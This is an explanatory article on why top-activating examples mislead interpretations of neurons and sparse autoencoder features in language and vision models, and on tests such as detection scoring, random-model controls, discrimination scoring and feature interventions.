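Clusters like these are enough to produce patterns among the top-ranked sentences. Suppose a latent space has two dimensions. Quora's questions about songs lie around $(5, 4)$ and its questions about arithmetic around $(1, 3)$, while Wikipedia's dated events lie around $(5, -4)$ and its football results around $(2, -3)$. If we rank sentences by the first coordinate, songs come top in Quora and dated events come top in Wikipedia, both with a value of 5. Songs come top only because no other Quora cluster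 has a larger first coordinate, and some cluster will lie furthest along any direction, including a random one.

The researchers tested this explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

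A few unusual sentences also recur among the top-ten examples. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences. Annotators also varied in how inclined they were to see patterns, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

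Some of BERT's neurons do track something that holds across corpora, but the ten top sentences from one corpus are a poor way to find them. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed a steady trend. In all four corpora, 1.9% of pairs did, whereas chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in just one corpus.

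### What one corpus can't settle

Two readings of neuron 221 fit its Wikipedia sentences: "historical events" and "sentences that begin with a date". Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of all possible inputs that fit each reading, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the corpus. If

$$R_1 \cap \mathcal{C} = R_2 \cap \mathcal{C},$$

every sentence in the corpus fits both readings or neither. No example from it can then favour one over the other, however strongly or weakly the sentence activates the neuron. In the terms of the number game, both readings have the same likelihood, so the inspector's choice depends entirely on the prior. A sentence such as "On 4 March I'm having my hair cut" would separate them, but an encyclopedia is unlikely to contain one.

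Collecting more examples helps to choose between readings only if they disagree about some input in the corpus. If they disagree about one input in 1,000, a random sample of 20 has a 98% chance of including no such input, while a random sample of 5,000 will almost certainly include at least one.

### The illusion in newer models

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the same illusion among the problems with using highly activating examples. Shi and colleagues conclude that a convincing description doesn't distinguish a model's coordinate from a random direction, at least in the setting the BERT study examined.

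Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar random-direction test on language models including Gemma-2-2B. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or, in one version, with each feature's direction kept close to its random starting point. They then had a language model describe the features and measured how well the descriptions predicted when the features were active. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The constrained features were less random than the BERT directions, because every version left some parts of the autoencoder free to learn. Still, the small difference in scores means that a good description is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

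*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) goes further by randomising the language model itself. Autoencoders trained on the random model's activations could still produce features whose descriptions scored about as well as those from a trained model. The paper suggests that such scores sometimes reflect simple statistics of the text. For example, even an untrained model gives the word "bridge" the same starting vector each time, so a feature could respond to it consistently. It would then be correct to describe the feature as "the word bridge", but wrong to conclude that the model had learned something about bridges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods, including heatmaps that still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights.

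The choice of corpus also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features on each of two general collections of web text. By one measure, the ten most interpretable features in one collection overlapped with the top ten in the other no more than expected by chance. Random selection probably explains much of this, because two samples from the same collection disagreed about as badly. Differences in subject matter can't easily explain it.

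### What the maximum hides

Even when a corpus contains every relevant kind of input, looking only at the examples with the highest values can mislead an inspector. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 inputs, of which only 200 show suspension bridges, and those 200 have the highest values. An inspector who looks at the top 20 will see only suspension bridges and be confident in a reading that covers 2% of the inputs on which the feature is active. If the inspector instead drew 20 active inputs at random, there is a 67% chance that none would show a suspension bridge.

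Interpreting a feature as "bridges" because its highest values occur on bridges can leave out most of its activity, even when higher values are given more weight. Suppose the feature is active on 10,000 inputs, 200 of them bridges. If the bridges have an average value of 10 and the other 9,800 inputs an average of 1, the bridges contribute 2,000 of a total of 11,800, or 17%.

Templeton and colleagues tested how well their readings of four features fit text that activated the features below their maximum. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations per feature, from 0 to 3, on how well the text matched the reading. The text nearly always matched when activations were strong, but matched less well as they weakened. At lower values, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions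 about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

The decline has several possible explanations, and ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. The value might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or how typical the example is, in which case the reading is basically right. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or overlapping features might interfere with one another. The reading might also be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly at low values.

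Templeton and colleagues argue that very weak activations mean little, and report that setting them to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstructions much worse. That is a reasonable argument about the weakest activations, but it doesn't apply to those in the middle of the range. They also chose these four features because their interpretations were straightforward, so interpretations of other features may be less accurate.

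O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found a bias that was visible in the middle of the range of scores but not at the top. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape could be identified by its position, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left.

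The researchers then drew six random images from near the point where the score changes from positive to negative. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and the other two showed squares elsewhere. The network apparently treated a position on the left as evidence for a square. Perhaps position matters mainly when the shape is less clear. Six images are weak evidence, but the network's latent vectors were also partly grouped by position.

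They found a more consequential case in a network that classifies celebrities' hair as blonde or not. Blonde women made up 14% of its training images and blonde men 1%. The images with scores near zero included many with hair between brown and blonde, and others with poor lighting. A third group showed blonde people with short hair or features associated with men, which suggested that the network was using signs of gender to judge hair colour. The researchers supported this diagnosis by retraining the network's last layer on a balanced selection of these images. Accuracy for the group it handled worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, though average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

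These tests all used output units, where zero is a natural midpoint at which to look for doubtful cases. A hidden neuron may have no such midpoint, and O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to future work.

### Checking where the answer is likely to be yes

The way inspectors test their ideas contributes to the error. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each fitted. A student who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

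Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six who were right tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and their ratio of sets that conflicted with their ideas to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79. The 22 who were wrong tried fewer than four sets, with an average ratio of 0.24, and 15 of them never tried a set that conflicted with their ideas. After learning that their rule was wrong, some students announced it again in different words.

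To reject "up by two", a student needs numbers that break that rule but fit Wason's, such as 1, 2, 10. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help because it breaks both rules, so Wason would say no either way.

Psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what is called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy. People tend to examine cases that they expect, or already know, to have the property they are interested in. Whether this strategy exposes a false hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a collection of similar games for language models, summarises their analysis in terms of sets. A positive test can fail and expose the mistake if the hypothesis is broader than the true rule, but every positive test succeeds if the hypothesis is narrower, as in Wason's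 task.

The strategy is often sensible. Suppose the corpus for the suspension-bridge feature has 100 million inputs, and only 9,800 of those without a suspension bridge activate the feature. An inspector who tested inputs without a suspension bridge at random would need about 10,000 attempts to find one that contradicts the reading.

Inspectors can use positive tests in two ways, and each misses a different mistake. They can browse inputs known to activate the feature, but all of these may fit a reading that is much too broad. They can also write new inputs that fit the reading and check whether the feature activates, which it may do every time even if the reading is much too narrow.

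Replacing the person with an AI model doesn't necessarily help. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models and people two tasks about correlations and one about conspiracy beliefs. Most of the models had a stronger tendency than people to find patterns that weren't there. None of the tasks involved interpreting activations, but the results are a reason to check the patterns an AI model finds as carefully as those a person finds.

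A suggested description can also influence what people see. In *DECODE* (2026), participants checked features using descriptions written by several AI models. One participant read the descriptions before the examples, which anchored their interpretation. Another looked at one feature's examples first, couldn't identify a concept, and adopted "careful examination of records" from the descriptions. This participant then returned to the examples, found several mismatches, and marked the description as needing revision.

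### Expecting the model to think as we do

Someone given no description still starts with expectations. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people first assume an AI system will decide as they would, then compare any explanation they see with the one they would have given.

In one study, participants looked at photographs and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each. The classifier had labelled 30 of the 89 photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. One group saw only the photographs, while another also saw heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the classifier. In a separate experiment, people outlined the regions they considered important for each label.

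The theory combines these measurements by Bayes' rule. The prior for a label $c$ is the share of people who choose it without a heatmap. The likelihood of a heatmap $e$, given that label and the photograph $x$, is

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big(-\lambda(1 - s_c)\big)$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the heatmap and the regions people outlined for that label, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity counts.

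Suppose 80% of people expect "toaster" and 20% expect "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to the regions people outline for a quill and 0.3 to those for a toaster, and $\lambda$ is 5. The heatmap then favours "quill" by a factor of $e^{5(0.8-0.3)}$, or about 12, which raises its probability from 20% to 75%. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers.

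The formula also implies that people would barely change their guess when an explanation suggests the classifier was using something they hadn't considered. If the heatmap has a similarity of only 0.1 to both sets of regions, the probability of "toaster" stays at 80%.

The study used heatmaps and a choice between two labels, so it doesn't directly show how people interpret top-activating examples. But if people reason about those examples in the same way, they will tend to choose the property they would use themselves to recognise what is in the pictures. Someone who recognises dogs by their ears would conclude that the channel detects ears, even if it responds to the texture of the fur.

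### Too narrow, too broad, or about a correlate

A reading can be wrong in three ways, and each requires different counterevidence. It can be too narrow, fitting only some of the inputs that activate the feature. It can be too broad, fitting all of those inputs but also others that don't activate the feature. Or it can describe a correlate, something that merely tends to accompany what activates the feature.

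*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The cat picture shows that "dogs" is too narrow a description. The three pictures that activate the neuron can't show that "animals" is too broad, because they all show animals. To find that out, the inspector needs a picture of an animal that doesn't activate the neuron, such as the bear.

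The label "suspension bridges" was too narrow for the feature with 10,000 active inputs. The mistake wasn't visible in the top examples, but a random sample of active inputs would probably have revealed it. The label "song meanings" was too narrow for neuron 221 for a different reason. The Quora corpus didn't include the dated events that also activate the neuron.

A correlation can mislead even someone who looks at the full range of activations. If dogs and grass always appear together in the corpus, the label "grass" fits a dog detector perfectly, and counterexamples, such as a dog on a carpet, have to come from outside the corpus.

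Broad readings seem to be common, partly because people write short labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed features that people had labelled in two language models. The labels averaged about three words, and 101 features, 14% of the total, had the label "plural nouns". The annotators' own notes limit some of these features to particular settings, such as algebra or scientific writing, although features in different layers could all respond to plural nouns in general.

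AI inspectors make similar mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the published label "web development instructions". Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to code in one programming language, Dart. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label fitted the examples, but most texts that fitted the label didn't activate the feature.

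*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, even though none of the new texts written to match those descriptions activated the features. In three of the eight cases, the way the texts began may have caused the failure. In the other five, the failure shows that the description is wrong but not how it is wrong. It might be too broad or name something that only correlates with what activates the feature.

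Sometimes the correct reading includes an exception that few people would think of. In *DECODE*, a feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short", and a separate feature for that word responded instead.

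Training a sparse autoencoder can produce such gaps, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one feature stands for an initial S and another for the word "short". If both have a value of 1 whenever "short" appears, the penalty on active features is 2. If the second feature's direction also includes the contribution of the initial S, that feature can reconstruct the vector alone, and the penalty falls to 1. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours leaving the first feature inactive on "short".

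The top examples of the first feature will all fit the natural reading, "words beginning with S". "Words beginning with S except 'short'" is more accurate, but most people would find it as unnatural as "powers of two except 32" and would be unlikely to consider it until they saw the feature fail to respond to "short".

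## Testing whether an association holds

The interpretation "words beginning with S" can be tested. It predicts that a feature will be active on "sand" and inactive on "river", and a researcher can check this by running the model on both words. An interpretation such as "aspects of language" makes no definite prediction about either word, so no result could count against it.

Even a short, plain label can leave it unclear which words should activate a feature. A feature labelled "color" might respond to that word alone, to variants such as "colors" and "coloring", or to any colour word, such as "red". *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes this ambiguity with a small formal language that has a different symbol for each of these cases. The language can also restrict a description to a context, so that "Green" counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". Descriptions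 in this language predicted the activations of GPT-2 and Gemma features about as well as ordinary English did, and their median length was only 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard kinds of English description.

### Telling active inputs from inactive ones

The simplest test gives a judge the reading and a set of new inputs without their activations. The judge picks the inputs that should activate the feature, and the inspector compares the picks with the real activations:

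$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{picked inputs that activate it}}{\text{all picked inputs}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{picked inputs that activate it}}{\text{all inputs that activate it}}$$

Suppose the judge rates ten texts from 0 to 10. The four that activate the feature get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the other six get 7, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the judge picks every text rated 5 or more, three of its five picks are right, and it finds three of the four activating texts. Precision is therefore 60% and recall is 75%. With a cut-off of 8, precision rises to 100% but recall falls to 50%.

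The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. The curve shows how recall rises as the judge accepts more false alarms. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. The example has $4 \times 6 = 24$ such pairs, and the active input has the higher rating in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that inactive inputs tend to get higher ratings than active ones.

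An interpretation that is too narrow lowers recall, because the judge rejects inputs that activate the feature, while one that is too broad lowers precision. An interpretation that names a correlate, such as "grass" for a dog detector, may not lower either if dogs and grass always appear together in the test set.

A test can also hide that a reading is too broad if active inputs are more common in the test than in the corpus. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of active inputs and 95% of inactive ones. If half the test inputs are active, its precision is 95%. In a corpus where one input in 1,000 is active, the same judge would label 95 active inputs and 4,995 inactive ones as active out of every 100,000, so its precision would be about 2%. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* cites earlier work that criticised the usual tests for favouring recall in this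 way and proposed adding inactive inputs that resemble the active ones.

### Descriptions written and scored by language models

People can't test millions of features by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had one language model describe the neurons of another, and researchers have since applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. An explainer model receives texts that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. An evaluator model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts.

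Researchers score these predictions in several ways. In simulation scoring, the evaluator predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. This is expensive, so many researchers use simpler questions. In detection scoring, the evaluator says whether each text activates the feature anywhere. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as accuracy over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of texts that the explainer hasn't seen:

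$$DS = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(c) = y(c)\}$$

Here $y(c)$ is 1 if any token in text $c$ activates the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}(c)$ is the evaluator's prediction. In fuzzing, the evaluator sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right topic but the wrong words can do well at detection and badly at fuzzing.

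These scores depend on which texts researchers choose from those that activate the feature. If they choose only texts that activate it strongly, an interpretation that fits only those texts will still have high recall, so some researchers sample from the whole range of activation.

Marking the active tokens may also fail to show what activated the feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cause may lie earlier in the text, because a transformer passes information from one token to another. One feature in the paper responds when a text refers again to something already mentioned. Marking the second mention doesn't show the explainer that the first one matters. The paper's method traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and hides the rest before the explainer sees the text.

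### Scoring pictures without people

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the two-choice task that earlier studies had given to people. The task has reference images that activate a unit strongly ($E^+$) or least ($E^-$), and two new images, of which $q^+$ activates it more than $q^-$. In place of the participant, they used a model that other researchers had tuned to match people's judgments of how alike two pictures look. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of image $q$ to the images in $E$, and let

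$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(c\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a positive constant that they set using 5% of the units with human scores. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of new images.

The score agrees closely with human results. Across the networks in the 2023 study of 767 units, each network's average machine score and average human score had a correlation of 0.98. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, and random variation in people's answers would limit even a perfect method to about 0.82. To test the score's predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 from those that nobody had tested. As predicted,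 236 new participants did better on the high-scoring units than people had done on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Scoring that many with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

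This procedure measures only whether new images resemble the reference images, without interpreting the unit, yet it reproduces people's scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may therefore have passed the two-choice task largely by matching pictures that looked alike. So a high score doesn't show that anyone's interpretation of the unit is right, although a low score does show that the unit's extreme images have little visible in common.

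### Writing new inputs

Detection tests use existing texts. Writing new texts that fit an interpretation can show that the interpretation is too broad or describes a correlate, but not that it is too narrow.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports a large test of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers showed a language model 15 short excerpts that activated a feature and had it write 10 new texts like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. They didn't give the model written descriptions of the feature. In early trials, descriptions had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some were too general.

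Most features had high sensitivity, but some that scored well on the description test did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on that test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, 23 on a fifth or fewer, and eight on none. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. Each feature was tested on ten new texts, so chance could explain some of the 82, but not plausibly the eight that were active on none. A feature that responds to 80% of such texts would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time.

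To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were new. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate the feature. The features were therefore inactive on texts that a person would have expected to activate them. At least one annotator was a member of the research team, but the blinding makes bias less likely.

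Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. These figures cover only features that stayed active when the researchers shortened the examples. This requirement excluded 79% of the features they examined in the larger autoencoders and 51% in the smaller ones, so we don't know how sensitive features are when they depend on a longer context.

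### Comparing the score with a control

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the usual methods of the time. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to argue that interpretability researchers should run their whole analysis on a system that can't contain what they are looking for, and check whether they still find it.

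A control of this kind can be statistical. Suppose an inspector scores a reading and then scores $B$ controls in the same way, and $b$ of the controls do at least as well. The p-value, the probability of ranking this high if the real case were just another control, is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 controls matches the real score, the p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Running many controls takes little compute because the model doesn't need retraining.

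Different controls rule out different explanations of a good score:

| Control | What the inspector can rule out if the real score is clearly higher |
|---|---|
| A random direction in the same model | Any direction would have given an equally good score |
| The same network with random weights | The score comes from the text and the network's design, not from training |
| A description of a different feature | The description is vague enough to fit many features |
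| Inputs that activate a similar feature | The description fits the similar feature equally well |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did in the BERT study. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar result for random weights in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, fuzzing scores were nearly the same whether the weights were random or trained. They fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Despite the similar scores, each feature in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety.

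*SAEBench* (2025) similarly compared features from a trained model with features from a random one. The trained model's features had only slightly better description scores, but they did clearly better on most tests with known answers, including one that predicts properties of a text from a few features. Part of that advantage came from the models themselves, since a probe on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. Training evidently produces structure that description scores mostly don't measure.

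### Shuffled descriptions of a robot's features

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements, in 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. They looked for sparse autoencoder features associated with success or failure, and had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when each feature became more active. A judge given only the description then rated new video clips, with another feature's description as a control.

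Over 12 pairings of a feature with a task, the descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.76. When Rogers and colleagues gave the judge another feature's description for the same clips, the average was 0.58. The right description did better in 11 of the 12 cases, but by very different amounts:

| Feature | Description | AUROC, right description | AUROC, another feature's description |
|---|---|---|---|
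| 748 | Lifting a book and carrying it towards a compartment | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 467 | Gripper hovering near a coffee pot's handle without moving the pot | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 132 | Placing the book in the compartment and releasing it | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 850 | Open gripper approaching a pot it hasn't yet grasped | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The description of feature 132 is accurate and would look excellent without the control. But a description of another feature predicts the activations almost as well, so it doesn't show what is particular to feature 132. Clips that matched the description of feature 850 tended to have lower activations for that feature. Each pairing had about two dozen clips, which gives the correlation a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the description may be uninformative rather than backwards. Rogers and colleagues treat the method as validated on average and each individual description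 as a hypothesis.

### Features that share a description

A description can pass a detection test while fitting many other features equally well. In the collection where people had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. A reader given a label would on average be as unsure which feature it meant as if they were choosing among about seven. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* points out that detection scoring can't reveal this, because two features with the same description that are active on the same test texts must get the same score.

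The paper proposes a harder test, called discrimination scoring. For a feature $f$, the inspector finds $k$ other features that tend to be active on the same texts. For each of these neighbours $g$, the inspector chooses a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. The score is the share of such pairs in which the judge, using the description of $f$, gives $t^+$ the higher rating:

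$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

For example, suppose $f$ responds to plural nouns in algebra and $g$ to plural nouns in biology. The description "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to choose "the roots of these polynomials" over "the cells of these plants", so it will score about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1. Texts like the one about cells are hard negatives, which are inactive inputs that a judge can't reject without a precise description.

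With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this test takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. The paper doesn't report any discrimination scores, so nobody has shown how many published descriptions would fail. It also offers a correction that takes less computation, which divides a description's score by the number of features that share the description. This seems too crude, because it would penalise an accurate description of a feature that has many duplicates.

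### Changing the quantity

None of these tests shows what the model does with a feature's value, which may need a different description. Some features in the same collection have labels that describe effects, such as "promotes plural verbs". A feature might be active on plural nouns and make "are" more likely than "is" as a later word. The description "plural nouns" would then be correct for its inputs but leave out its effect.

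Researchers test a claim about a feature's effect by changing the feature's value and observing the output. Boggust and colleagues had their evaluator compare a description with the texts a model generated when they amplified a feature and when they removed it. This test is needed even when a description has a high detection score, because earlier research cited in *Descriptive Collision* found that such descriptions don't necessarily predict the effects of changing the feature. *FADE* (2025) combines this kind of test with three tests of what activates the feature, and reports that methods relying on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

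For image models, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turned the change into a picture. They trained sparse autoencoders on two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which represent each patch of an image by a vector $h$. If a feature has the value $z$ in a patch and the direction $w$, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

If a feature's activation $z$ is 3, multiplying it by $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature by subtracting $3w$, where $w$ is the feature's direction, and multiplying it by $\gamma = 2$ doubles the feature by adding $3w$. The edit changes only the patches where the feature is most active. The result then passes through the model's last layer and is decoded into an image. In one case, photographs that did and didn't activate a feature suggested that it had to do with a bird's pale tail, but it could also have had to do with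 the tail's pose or with flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail white, which favoured the colour interpretation.

To find out whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two photographs activated a feature more. They chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision model, and five pairs of photographs per feature. The photographs in each pair were more alike than those in 99% of random pairs, which made the prediction harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3.

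| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding photographs with low activations helped most, raising accuracy by about 2 to 7 percentage points over top examples alone. Adding the edited pictures to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of eight cases across the two vision models, with changes ranging from −0.7 to 1.8 points. For an inspector with limited time, looking at low-activating photographs is therefore a better first step than editing pictures.

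Describing the pictures in words lost some of the evidence. In a smaller test with 200 features, the language model was right 72.9% of the time when given all the pictures and 67.1% when given only a sentence it had written about them.

The edits were also unreliable. Gu and colleagues fed the decoded pictures back into DINOv3 and found that the feature's value had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An inspector should make this check before drawing conclusions from an edited picture. Even if the value moves as intended, the decoder may have added details of its own that support the wrong reading.

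A test that tries to change the output of the model under study doesn't rely on the decoder, but it is hard to interpret when it finds no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If an inspector removes a feature the model normally uses, another pathway may still produce the same answer. Several incompatible accounts of a network can also fit the same results equally well, and comparing the network with a random one doesn't show which is right.

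### Why descriptions fail

A bad score doesn't show whether the description or the feature is at fault. *DECODE* tried to separate these causes for all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had described each feature, and three experts compared the descriptions with examples from every part of the feature's range. Each expert assigned about 100 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's labels assigned the rest.

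| Diagnosis | Meaning | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a shared topic, field or tone | 1–4% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a shared word part or other surface pattern | 0.4–7% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1–0.3% |

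By this count, most failures come from the features. Better descriptions won't help with a feature whose examples have nothing in common, though retraining the autoencoder might. The splits were rare, but tests of one feature at a time can't find them. The descriptions of the "sta" feature and the "state" feature were both accurate, and an expert noticed the problem only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.

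Automatic scores often missed the noisy features. A rule based on scores and fixed cut-offs classified 58% of them as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. However, the rule was lenient, because it accepted an average score as low as 0.35 when guessing gives 0.5. The experts recognised fewer of the well-explained features, 55% to 75% compared with the rule's 84%.

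These percentages are rough. One of the researchers supplied the correct answers after consulting a language model's reasoning, and the answers covered only 233 features, many chosen because they were ambiguous. The labels that experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a 0-to-1 measure of overall agreement with those answers, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The three experts agreed that noise was the most common fault, but they differed widely on how often a description had missed syntax or context.

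Sometimes the reader made the mistake. The expert who read descriptions before examples rejected the description "missing" after finding few matches for that idea in a feature's examples. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed their mind. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature became active, because the fixed examples couldn't answer every question.
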